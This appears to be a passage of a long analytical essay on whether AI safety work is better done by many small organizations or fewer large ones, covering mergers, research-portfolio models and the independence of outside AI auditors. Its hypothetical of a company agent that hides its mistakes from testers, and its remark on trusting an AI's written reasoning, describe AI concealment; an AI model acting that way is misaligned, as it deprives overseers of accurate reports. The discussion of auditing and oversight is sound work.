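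Gooen believed that large technology companies turn talent into market value more efficiently than start-ups, and he saw their higher salaries as one sign of this. A reader replied that high pay can also come from market power, and cited a 2023 paper by Akcigit and Goldschlag on inventors who change jobs. It found that joining an established firm rather than a young one raised an inventor's earnings by 12.6% and lowered their innovative output by 6 to 11%. Gooen doubted the output figure. He thought large companies would decentralize if that made their people more productive, and that the measure might miss inventions that become influential because a large firm builds them into its products. Both objections are speculative, and the finding is at least a reason not to treat pay as a measure of useful research.

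Gooen also compared Apple with Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. Since 2005, Y Combinator's companies had grown to a combined value of $600 billion, while Apple alone had grown from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion. A reader compared percentage growth instead. Airbnb had grown about 46,000-fold, from $1.8 million when Y Combinator invested to $83 billion, while Apple had grown about 90-fold.

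The two measures give opposite results because the companies started at very different sizes. Percentage growth favors companies that started near zero, while absolute growth favors large ones like Apple, which at $2.7 trillion could add the value of Y Combinator's whole portfolio by growing another 22%. A funder deciding where to put its next million dollars should care about the return on that million, so percentage growth is closer to what it needs.

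But the funder can't know in advance which start-up will be Airbnb, so it needs to know the average return, including the failures. The same reader cited a review that put the average for angel investors, who back very young companies, at 35% a year, but warned that such numbers are dubious. Apple's 90-fold growth over about 18 years is 28% a year, and Apple was chosen for its success too. The comparison gives little reason to think that either size of organization is generally much more efficient than the other.

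### What happens when charities grow or merge?

Studies of charities are closer to the question, and they disagree about economies of scale. Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) reports that, in the 2014 tax filings of 10,754 New York-area nonprofits, larger organizations spent a 15 to 50% smaller share of their spending on administration. That effect was modest compared with the differences among organizations of the same size, which suggests that many could save more by improving how they work than by growing. Van der Heijden (2013), in *Small is beautiful?*, studied 1,196 Dutch fundraising charities from 2005 to 2009, including many with an income below €1 million, and found no economies of scale in administration.

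These studies probably overstate the savings from a merger like the one in the example. The median New York nonprofit spent 12.8% on administration, and a quarter spent 19% or more, according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs. The ten small organizations have 15 of their 80 people on overhead, or about 19%. In the merged organization, accountants would usually count the nine team managers as a research cost, so only the director and four operations staff would count as administration. The reported administrative share could fall to about 6% even though the merger had freed only one person from overhead.

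If growing saves money, most of the savings come while an organization is still small. Kahler and Sargeant (2002), in *The size effect in the administration costs of charities*, found that the administrative share of a charity's budget is roughly *a* + *b*/size, where *b* reflects costs that every charity has to pay. Under that formula, doubling from eight people to 16 saves ten times as much, as a share of the budget, as doubling from 80 to 160. Two five-person organizations might therefore gain from merging even if a single giant organization would be a bad idea.

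About 1% of US nonprofits merge or are acquired each year, according to the business school Chicago Booth. Many people expected a wave of mergers after the 2008 recession reduced funding, but Kellogg School of Management (2016) reports that it never came in the Chicago area. Merging took time and money, and the right partner was hard to find. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Why Nonprofit Mergers Continue to Lag* explains that talks can break down over the boards or jobs for senior staff. Companies often give departing executives a large payout, but Gooen noted that nonprofits can't do this as easily, so their leaders have less reason to agree.

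Most organizations that do merge seem pleased with the result. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Nonprofit Mergers That Work* describes interviews about 25 Chicago mergers, selected from 60 that took place between 2004 and 2014. In 88% of them, both sides thought they were better off. But the interviewees were judging their own decisions, and nobody compared the merged organizations with similar charities that had stayed separate. In 80% of the mergers, the two organizations had also worked together before. One of the most successful pairs, two disability charities, took five years to go from first talks to merger.

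Research on health care uses comparison groups, and its results are mixed. *Mergers and Quality Provision in Healthcare* followed US nursing homes from 1999 to 2019. Homes that joined a chain received 8% fewer citations for health deficiencies over the next three years but provided less direct care. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) compared 172 merged hospitals with 266 independent ones and found that deaths from heart attacks, strokes and some other conditions fell more at the merged ones. A review covered by Becker's Hospital Review in *Hospital mergers don’t improve quality* found no evidence that mergers generally improve care. Hospitals differ from research groups in almost every way, but these results are a reason to distrust success rates of around 90% based on participants' reports.

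### Can organizations share services without sharing a boss?

An organizer of AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together on research projects, distinguished two kinds of centralization that people often call by the same name. The organizer wanted more administrative centralization, where a few legal and administrative bodies serve many projects, and less power centralization, where a few bosses direct many people. In the organizer's experience, people get more done when they can start projects without asking permission.

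In the example, sharing administration would reduce overhead as much as merging. If the ten organizations keep their ten directors but share four operations staff, 14 of the 80 people work on overhead, the same as in the single large organization. They could also share payroll, health insurance and legal advice. Nobody has to give up control of their own project just to save on overhead.

Organizations that share a back office still can't move each other's researchers to more urgent work. Gooen suggested partial remedies, such as letting staff work at a related organization for a few months, or hiring someone from another organization without repeating the whole application process. These would help employees more than they would help someone trying to staff an urgent project, since any director could still refuse.

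Another reader worried that mergers would concentrate power in a field where a few funders already have so much. The reader proposed combining small organizations into a society with 50 to 500 members, who would elect the board and exclude anyone recently affiliated with the main centers of power. The society would have one management, which its members could replace. Nobody in the discussion had tried this, and elections could slow the society down, when moving quickly was much of the reason for merging.

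Founders and early employees may also work harder because they feel the organization is theirs. Gooen granted that he would be less motivated and less productive running QURI inside a mediocre organization. But he had started the work at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, and had liked a lot about it. He left largely because the university was a poor place for software projects, and he thought a flexible host with good resources could be great. So the researcher with the four-person project should probably compare founding with the terms an employer offers her, particularly how much control she would have over the work.

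One reader challenged supporters of mergers to spend ten minutes going through a list of organizations and propose specific ones, then tried it and found it harder than expected. The reader's best ideas were a shared support body for animal charities and a common back office for national groups that promote effective giving. Organizations that looked like duplicates often turned out to disagree about what to do. But the list left out most small AI safety organizations, so the exercise is weak evidence about them. Gooen still thought that some AI safety groups with the same funders could at least partly merge, but he didn't want to name any because the people there would be upset. Nobody in the discussion named two AI safety organizations that should merge.

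Gooen accepted that an individual founder often has little choice, but he thought the field had sometimes made a mistake by leaving founders no alternative.

### What AI safety organizations have done since

Mergers between AI safety organizations appear to be very rare. No prominent one seems to have taken place in 2025 or 2026, though two tiny groups could have merged unnoticed. At the national rate of 1% a year, about one of the 116 organizations on McAleese's two lists would merge annually, so the rarity of mergers doesn't show that the field is unusually resistant to them.

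Closures can disrupt services that other organizations share. AI Safety Support, which helped newcomers and acted as a fiscal sponsor for other projects, closed before 2025. A commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* blamed the closure entirely on a lack of funding and added that such a group is hard to restart because people who don't get paid move on. Organizations save money by sharing a back office, but its closure would disrupt all of them.

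Gooen's own organization, QURI, has also wound down. It went into maintenance mode after a year in which he did most of the work himself. He felt constrained by the cost of computing, had become more worried about short timelines, and had an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He thought his small team had been efficient for its budget but couldn't move as fast as he would have liked.

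Funders have consolidated somewhat. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to individuals and new projects, is closing. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that about $2.8 million will go to existing applications and other projects. Another $0.9 million will start an AI safety fund inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, an established charity that can handle the new fund's administration.

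Some funders now support larger organizations than they did when Gooen wrote. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced that several funders had given the research nonprofit that amount to expand. The founders of Resolution, a new alignment organization funded by Coefficient Giving, intend it to be large from the start. They plan to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once and expect that any of them could fail. If one does, they can move the people working on it to another. Gooen thought small organizations lacked this flexibility.

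## Do more organizations mean more research directions?

Resolution's founders planned several approaches because nobody knows which agenda will make advanced AI safe. The same uncertainty is an argument for having many organizations, since the field should try several agendas and a separate organization can keep its agenda going after everyone else has lost interest. The case for trying several agendas is much stronger than the case for giving each one its own organization.

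### When does it pay to run projects in parallel?

The economist Richard Nelson studied this question for the US Air Force at RAND, a research institute. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he favored parallel projects when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it takes another $100 million and 50 months. When the Air Force builds several prototypes, it finishes a good one if there is one. The last column of the table adds $1 million for every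 month until completion, which is Nelson's assumed cost of delay.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0M | 58.0 months | $148.0M |
| Two at once | $88.0M | 50.8 months | $138.8M |
| Three at once | $90.8M | 46.5 months | $137.3M |
| Four at once | $96.5M | 43.9 months | $140.4M |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4M | 65.7 months | $146.1M |

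A second prototype is worth more than it costs because it raises the chance of a good design from 40% to 64%. Nelson concluded that three at once was best. Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the strategy in the last row, where the Air Force tries a second design only if the first is poor. That strategy is the cheapest and the slowest, and it would be the best if a month's delay cost less than about $0.5 million. The case for parallel work therefore depends on how urgent the problem is.

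The example also depends on a test flight showing which design is good. Alignment research has few tests like that, so a funder may have to keep paying for several agendas without learning which ones to drop.

### How much does another agenda add?

Suppose there are five agendas, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Now suppose that all five agendas rely on the same assumption, for instance that an AI system's written reasoning shows what it is really doing. If the assumption is wrong, which has a 50% chance, all five fail. If it is right, each has a 20% chance of success. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 34%. Adding more agendas that rely on this assumption could never raise that chance above 50%.

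Imagine that the researcher with the four-person project adds a sixth agenda, also with a 10% chance of success. She raises the total chance of success by 3.3 percentage points if her tests rely on the same assumption as the other five agendas, and by 6.6 points if they don't. An agenda that avoids the shared assumption would therefore need only a 5% chance of success to add as much as one that relies on it and has a 10% chance. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why a founder should ask what would make her project fail and whether it would also make the other projects fail.

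### How many people does an agenda need?

More agendas also mean fewer people on each. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists choosing between two methods of finding a molecule's structure. If they all choose the more promising method and only the other one works, they never find the structure. In one version of his model, *n* people using a method have a *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)) chance of success, where *p* is the method's chance with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly adding people raises the chance toward *p*. For simplicity, Kitcher assumed the two methods can't both succeed.

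With 20 researchers, a *k* of 0.1, and two methods with a *p* of 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of success is 26% if everyone uses the better method. The best division puts 12 researchers on the better method and 8 on the other, which raises the chance to 32%. But if there are only four researchers, they should all use the better method.

In that version, the first few people on a method help the most. In Kitcher's other version, progress is slow until a method attracts a critical mass. Suppose an agenda needs 20 people to reach its full chance of success. Under his formula, a group of five has only about 16% of that chance. If the 20 people split into four such groups working on equally promising agendas, the chance that at least one group succeeds would be less than two-thirds of the chance they would have if they all worked on one agenda. McAleese's median technical organization has five people,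 so which version is closer to the truth matters a lot. Theoretical work may be more like the first version, and large experiments more like the second.

Kitcher also asked whether researchers would spread out without anyone telling them to. He supposed that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. Some people then leave the crowded method for the other one. In the example with 20 researchers, 15 would settle on one method and 5 on the other, giving them a 31% chance of success, nearly as good as the best division. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, similarly argued that rewarding only the first discoverer spreads effort well when a second success adds little.

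This works less well if a method needs a critical mass, because one person who switches to it achieves almost nothing. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A founder who recruits three colleagues can do this on a small scale, and so can a team leader in a large company if her employer agrees.

In Kitcher's model, the prize goes to whoever solves the problem, but AI safety funders award grants before anyone knows whether an agenda works. Someone who moves to a less crowded agenda may therefore find it harder to get funding.

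### Keeping an unpopular idea alive

In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients. He had used a stain that shows the species that causes ulcers poorly. Most researchers gave up on the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, and few returned to it until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacteria decades later. They won a Nobel Prize for this in 2005.

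The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this history to motivate a simulation published in 2010. Scientists chose between two methods, one slightly better than the other, and learned from their own results and those of their neighbors. Groups in which each scientist had only two neighbors settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, because a misleading early result didn't turn everyone away from the better method at once. Making the scientists stubborn had a similar benefit. But when they were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree. Zollman concluded that a field needs to stay diverse for a while and then converge.

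Gooen disliked small organizations' reluctance to give up a mission, but that reluctance may provide some of this stubbornness. It would have been useful in a laboratory studying stomach bacteria in 1955, though it wastes money for years if the idea is bad.

Separate organizations don't provide the isolation in Zollman's model, though, since their staff read the same papers and forums. Groups can also preserve variety without isolation. *Better than Best*, a later modeling study, found that a completely connected group can outperform a very sparsely connected one if its members switch to an approach better than their own instead of all copying the best one. People at one large organization could work this way too.

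Another well-known model gives less support than it first seemed to. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon (2009) represented research approaches as points on a landscape with two hills, where height was a project's importance. They compared "followers", who prefer approaches that others have tried, with "mavericks", who avoid them, and reported that even slightly more diversity greatly increased a community's productivity. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) traced most of this benefit to programming errors. For example, scientists in the comparison group were supposed to keep walking across flat ground, but the code made them stand still 98% of the time. Ten of these scientists took 6,075 steps on average to find both peaks, while ten who wandered randomly until they reached a hill took 249.

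Alexander and his co-authors then built a more general landscape and found that dividing the work helped only in particular circumstances, which scientists may have no way of recognizing. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) changed other assumptions and did find a benefit from combining explorers and followers, with one restriction. The models make it plausible that a field can settle on one approach too early, but a funder can't use them to determine how many agendas AI safety should have.

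### Does each agenda need its own organization?

Hobbhahn compared alignment with the Manhattan Project, which ran rival approaches within a single program. According to Scherer, US defense authorities initially backed five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. Opinions about which method was best changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favorites in December 1941, but the authorities canceled the centrifuge plant in November 1942.

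Gooen thought that larger organizations could do the same in AI safety. Many corporate laboratories give their teams a lot of autonomy. He had also heard that Convergent Research, a nonprofit, runs its "focused research organizations" as largely independent projects that share legal and operations support. He thought that having to start an organization for every idea could restrict creative people.

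When one organization runs every agenda, its leaders can end them all with one decision. If the five independent agendas belong to one organization, and there is a 30% chance that its leaders abandon all of them, the chance of at least one success falls from 41% to 29%. If five separate organizations each have a 30% chance of closing, it falls to 30%. Separation adds less than two percentage points because each agenda is unlikely to succeed anyway. If the small organizations each have a 40% chance of closing, the chance of at least one success is 27%, which is lower than with the single organization. How likely each agenda is to be canceled may therefore matter more than whether one decision can cancel them all.

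The case for separate organizations is stronger in politics, where one group can't easily campaign for and against the same bill. Anton Leicht's *The Flood* (2026) describes a draft federal law that would have strengthened oversight of the most advanced AI systems in exchange for overriding many state laws. Prominent AI safety groups rejected it. They expected a better deal later, and many of their allies would never have accepted the exchange. Leicht, who liked the draft, wants a set of "uncorrelated bets", with different groups able to speak to different politicians. He also thinks opponents can more easily attack a movement that consists of a few similar organizations.

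Leicht acknowledges that a united movement can put all its money behind the strategy most likely to pass a law, and that a new group offering concessions could undermine an older group holding out for more. A failed political campaign can damage its allies, while a failed research agenda mostly wastes its own budget. Leicht accepts that his approach would bring such conflicts, but he thinks they would be worth it while nobody knows which policy is best. That seems reasonable for untested policies.

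### Do founders choose new directions?

Even where separate organizations would help, founders may all choose similar work. A commenter on a proposed program for starting AI safety organizations argued that founders tend to have the skills existing employers want, and that they apply to the same funders, who judge them by the same proxies, such as whether they can explain a clear path to impact. The commenter added that if every kind of organization became a little easier to start, founders would still tend to start the easiest kinds first.

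The commenter's argument is about incentives and includes no data, but it fits a field in which one funder supplies more than half of the philanthropic money. It also fits older work on competition in research. Dasgupta and Maskin's *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) points out that many possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge, so rival teams choose from much the same list. Some duplication is useful because any one attempt may fail. But Tandon's *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, which models firms competing to make discoveries, found that too many firms can enter, even when each does less research than would be best for society. AI safety funders can turn applicants away, so they could prevent excess entry if they noticed it.

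The length of grants matters too. The commenter thought that funders who expect a worked-out agenda within a few months select against neglected ideas. A team that tries something risky with six months of funding may no longer exist afterward. The commenter therefore suggested guaranteeing two years for exploratory work, or at least supporting the people for that long if the organization itself is uncertain. The six-month trial that Hobbhahn recommended can show whether a team works well together, but it is a poor test of an agenda that needs a year of thinking first.

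Hobbhahn didn't think a new organization needed a great agenda. Its staff could spend a year or so replicating other people's work, extending existing agendas or taking on projects that other organizations wanted done. They would build skills and eventually develop their own ideas. This is sensible advice for training researchers, but it weakens the argument from diversity. The organization adds no new direction during that year, and it may never add one, because by then it has hired people and made promises to funders based on its original direction. The commenter noted that organizations rarely change direction radically unless they intended to from the beginning. The commenter also thought Hobbhahn had left out the option of spending the time understanding the problem and looking for new approaches.

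Replication does have value of its own. Felipe Romero's *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Strevens's defense of rewarding only the first discoverer depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. If many findings don't, a field needs people to check them, but rewarding only the first discoverer gives nobody a reason to do it. An organization that starts with replication could protect the field from another mistake like Palmer's. It would have to use different methods, since another laboratory using Palmer's stain would probably have missed the bacteria too.

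Funders can diversify research directions without waiting for founders to do so. They could reserve part of their budget for agendas they consider unlikely to work, or hold a lottery among good proposals that reviewers disagree about. A dominant funder can do this more easily than many small ones, because it sees most of the field and needs nobody else's agreement. But if its staff all share a mistaken assumption, its list of unlikely agendas may still leave out the right one.

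### Are small teams more original?

The best-known evidence that small groups produce newer ideas is a 2019 study by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans. They scored more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects on how "disruptive" each was. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. Small teams tended to score higher, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it wasn't simply that more original people prefer small teams.

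Alexander Petersen and colleagues later criticized the score itself. Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, so later authors are more likely to cite both a paper and its sources, which pushes scores toward zero. Teams have grown over the same period, so comparisons across time can exaggerate the connection between large teams and low scores.

A more basic problem for someone choosing between employers is that this research defines a team as the list of authors on a paper, and a company with 1,000 employees can publish papers by three people. The study supports small project teams, which Gooen's larger organization could also have. Akcigit and Goldschlag's finding that inventors became less innovative after joining established firms is closer to the founder's choice, because it compares employers. But it measures how much individual inventors produced, and the inventors in a field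 could all be very productive while working on the same thing.

### What do AI safety organizations work on?

A direct test would be to count how many organizations pursue each agenda and check whether new organizations add new agendas. Good data on this are hard to find. A forum user once asked whether anyone had systematically matched AI safety organizations to the dangers they work on, such as misuse or deceptive systems, and got no reply.

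Research papers provide some indirect evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics, a neighboring field that studies harms such as unfair treatment by algorithms. The safety papers focused mostly on anticipating risks from AI capabilities, while the ethics papers focused more on injustice and harms that had already occurred. An AI model classified 95.4% of the papers as not engaging with the disagreements between the fields.

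The two communities have maintained distinct approaches for years, as supporters of separate organizations hope new ones will. But both also worked on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh thought they were missing chances to learn from each other. The two communities are also whole fields with different priorities and funding sources. Ten new safety organizations that share a funder and a forum would be much less separate.

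The collection also can't show how much variety small organizations add within AI safety. It drew partly on the output of 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers, so it probably missed many obscure groups with unusual ideas. Counting papers by topic would also be a poor substitute for counting organizations, because one large laboratory can publish on 20 topics while five small organizations all publish on the same one.

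## Which work needs an organization of its own to be independent?

A large organization can run many agendas, but outsiders have little reason to trust it when it audits itself. Gooen thought effective altruists started too many nonprofits, yet he made an exception for work that consists largely of evaluating senior people or other organizations. He also made exceptions for projects that could get a parent organization into serious legal or reputational trouble, and for those whose main donors wouldn't give to an existing organization.

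An evaluator needs independence from the companies it judges, and sometimes from its own funders. A researcher with an unpopular opinion needs independence from a parent organization that worries about its reputation. A project that shares a legal body with others may want legal independence to protect it from the others' debts and lawsuits. Registering a new nonprofit solves some of these problems much better than others.

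### Judging AI companies from outside

Suppose the researcher with the four-person project runs her tests at the AI company and finds that its newest agent hides many of its mistakes. Her managers could delay the results, narrow the next test or keep the report private. Even if they never interfered, outsiders couldn't know whether the company had held back worse results.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside experts with deep access to AI companies' non-public information to check the companies' safety claims. They propose four levels of assurance, and at the highest, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two aren't feasible yet. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research or AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits,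 so their organizations could benefit if companies wanted more audits.

Working outside the company isn't enough to make an evaluator independent. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, but in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it said it had audited neither. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. An outside group working under those terms can do little more to warn the public than a team inside the company.

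The terms have improved since then. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies had no editorial control over the report, but they could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, so a company could still keep the most damaging evidence private.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR had too few staff for this and that Anthropic could withdraw the access at any time. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shared a research center with some of them. A new organization would probably have the same problems,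 since its founders would come from the same community and it would still need Anthropic's permission.

### Who pays the evaluator?

Evaluators have very different rules about company money. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a lot of free model access. This policy is expensive because, as METR's head Elizabeth Barnes explained, it has to compete with those companies for staff.

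Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the companies Apollo evaluates generally pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Apollo refuses grants and investments from these companies and doesn't let staff evaluate a company in which they have a financial interest.

FAR.AI also charges companies, but it caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total (*We are committed to transparency*). It has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish, though it signs non-disclosure agreements that often prevent it from commenting on unreleased models.

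AVERI accepts money that METR would refuse. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists several non-executive employees of leading AI companies among AVERI's donors, though no donor provides most of its funding. AVERI mostly works on how others should conduct audits, so these donations matter less than they would if it judged the donors' employers every year.

An auditor's independence depends on how much of its income comes from each client, as well as on the rules. An auditor funded entirely and equally by six AI companies would lose 17% of its budget if one dropped it after a harsh report. An auditor at FAR.AI's cap would lose 10% if every AI company left at once, but it would need donors to supply most of the rest. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for assessments as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes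 that companies pay into a common fund. No single company could then punish an auditor by refusing to pay it, although the companies together could still shrink a voluntary fund by paying less into it.

### Does new demand for auditors call for new organizations?

Illinois has passed the first US state law that requires outside audits of AI companies. From January 2028, developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. A company's own safety team therefore can't do these audits.

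The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need. But the audited company can make them read it on site and forbid them to copy it or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a copy, with redactions to protect things like trade secrets and security.

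Some demand for independent auditors will come sooner. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that included independent audits, but the accord had no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

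Commercial firms already compete for this kind of work. One of them is Schellman, a security assessor that sells AI assurance. Its CEO, Avani Desai, asked in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who would audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor called for rules to stop careless competitors from undercutting careful ones. Both have a commercial interest in how the government sets those rules, but the danger they describe is real.

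Suppose each auditor has an independent 20% chance of approving a company with a serious safety problem. If the company can sound out three auditors and hire the most lenient, its chance of approval rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With ten auditors, it rises to 89%. More auditing organizations could therefore make audits less reliable unless somebody stops companies from shopping around. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. The Illinois audit provisions contain no rule against replacing a strict auditor the following year.

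The number of auditors the field needs also depends on how thorough the audits are. If auditing each of the six companies takes five people full time, the field needs 30 auditors, about as many as METR's technical staff in September 2025. If it takes 20 people per company, the field needs 120, more than twice the technical staff of METR and Apollo combined. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's security, governance and internal use of AI as well as its models, which suggests a number closer to 120.

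There may well be room for new auditors. But the researcher could also join METR, Apollo or the UK AI Security Institute and be just as independent of the company whose models she tests. She needs a new organization only if the existing evaluators won't take on her project, or if there are too few of them to do the work.

Taking the company job first could make auditing harder later. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. If auditors adopt them, she might have to wait before evaluating her former employer, and she would probably have to sell any shares she had received.

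### Independence from funders

A group that gets nearly all its money from one donor may hesitate to criticize that donor or pursue work the donor dislikes. Founding a separate organization does not help if the same donor pays for it, which is likely in a field with one dominant funder. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged this concentration of funding and invited other donors to correct Coefficient's blind spots. Many of Coefficient's top grantees wanted only a minority of their money from any single source.

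This preference can leave a founder with less money. Suppose the researcher needs $1.6 million for two years and wants no more than half of it from Coefficient, so she has to raise $800,000 elsewhere. If she raises only $500,000, she can take only $500,000 from Coefficient, even if it would pay for the rest, and her budget shrinks by more than a third, to $1 million.

METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, but METR is well known and has had years to find them. A four-person team will more likely start with one or two grants. It could raise money from investors instead, but they may push it to make products that sell and, if it audits AI companies, to keep its clients happy.

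A separate organization helps when it matters who the donors are. Coefficient observed that right-of-center policy groups benefit from right-of-center funders, and groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. A conservative policy team inside a charity that depends on Dustin Moskovitz's money would find it hard to present itself as independent of him. The donors' identity matters much less for a technical project like the researcher's.

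### Freedom to say unpopular things

A former researcher at Rethink Priorities said the charity became more cautious as it grew, because it had more to lose. Articles took longer because reviewers checked every claim more closely than the researcher thought worthwhile. The researcher never published preliminary findings on topics that looked unpromising, because getting them through review would have taken too much time. The researcher also found it hard to say that work on wild animal welfare was not very promising, because the charity had to fund its own wild animal welfare team and stay on good terms with other organizations.

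That last example is the most worrying. Quality control slows publication, and an evaluator whose findings companies will dispute probably needs careful review anyway. But an organization that discourages negative conclusions about its own programs misleads readers about what its staff believe. The account comes from one person at one charity, though the head of Rethink Priorities agreed that larger organizations tend to avoid risk. He thought the greater boldness of small ones was both good and bad.

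Employers can reduce the problem without splitting up by letting staff speak for themselves. The head of Rethink Priorities said he was speaking only for himself when he made these comments. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes a similar disclaimer that its authors' employers don't necessarily endorse it, which allowed people from many organizations to sign. Disclaimers work less well when the subject is the employer's own product.

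Small organizations can't fully escape other people's reputations either. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. A new legal entity run by people from that movement would face the same attack.

### Other projects' lawsuits and debts

Effective Ventures was a charity that housed several well-known effective altruism projects. It ran into serious difficulties when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. Gooen had heard that these difficulties affected every project Effective Ventures housed, including ones with no connection to FTX. He wasn't convinced that Effective Ventures had been too large. He guessed that it had about 100 employees, compared with about 1,600 at the Gates Foundation.

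The number of projects in one legal body can matter more than the number of employees. Suppose 12 projects each have a 2% chance per year of causing a legal claim that would bankrupt whichever body they belong to. If each project has its own legal body, it faces a 2% risk of bankruptcy per year. If all 12 share one, that risk rises to 22% (1 − 0.98¹²), because a claim against any project would bankrupt the body they all depend on.

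This exaggerates the danger, because a larger charity can afford better lawyers and more insurance, and it may survive a claim that would ruin a small one. But it would have to cut the risk from each project to about a twelfth of its original level to bring the shared risk back down to 2%.

A reader with some knowledge of the law replied that a large charity can put risky projects into wholly owned subsidiaries. If it keeps each subsidiary's affairs properly separate, a lawsuit against one project is much less likely to reach the others. Careful accounting can also protect money that donors gave for a specific purpose. The head of Rethink Priorities, who considered shared legal risk the biggest drawback of centralization, said his charity was thinking about setting up such a subsidiary.

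The collapse of FTX was also hard on people who had no organization at all. FTX's charitable fund had given grants directly to individuals, many of whom were poorly equipped to handle the legal risk that followed. The same reader thought the safest grantees would have been small, properly run corporations, since each would have had little money worth suing for and their employees would probably have been shielded from lawsuits. Others thought more large organizations would have helped, because the individuals could have gone to them for help.

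A project that uses fiscal sponsorship to avoid overhead takes on some of its sponsor's legal risk. The project can leave its sponsor later, as FAR.AI did when it incorporated in October 2022 after spending most of that year as a sponsored project.

### How independent can a safety team inside a company be?

Recent evidence from OpenAI is discouraging. The company has closed two successive alignment teams since 2024. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary of the story, executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack.

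These cases all come from one company, and outsiders might never hear about successes, such as a safety team at Anthropic or Google DeepMind persuading managers to delay a model. Still, some insiders appear to want outside oversight. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from AI company employees who, according to Brundage, "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Brundage was describing his own donors, so this is weak evidence of what employees in general think.

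New rules give inside teams somewhat more protection. The Illinois law requires large developers to maintain an anonymous channel for safety concerns. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), employees who use it must receive monthly updates, and officers and directors must receive a summary every quarter. Under the White House accord, companies are supposed to have an independent board committee review their compliance. A researcher could use these channels to raise concerns above her manager, but they don't protect her budget or give her the right to publish.

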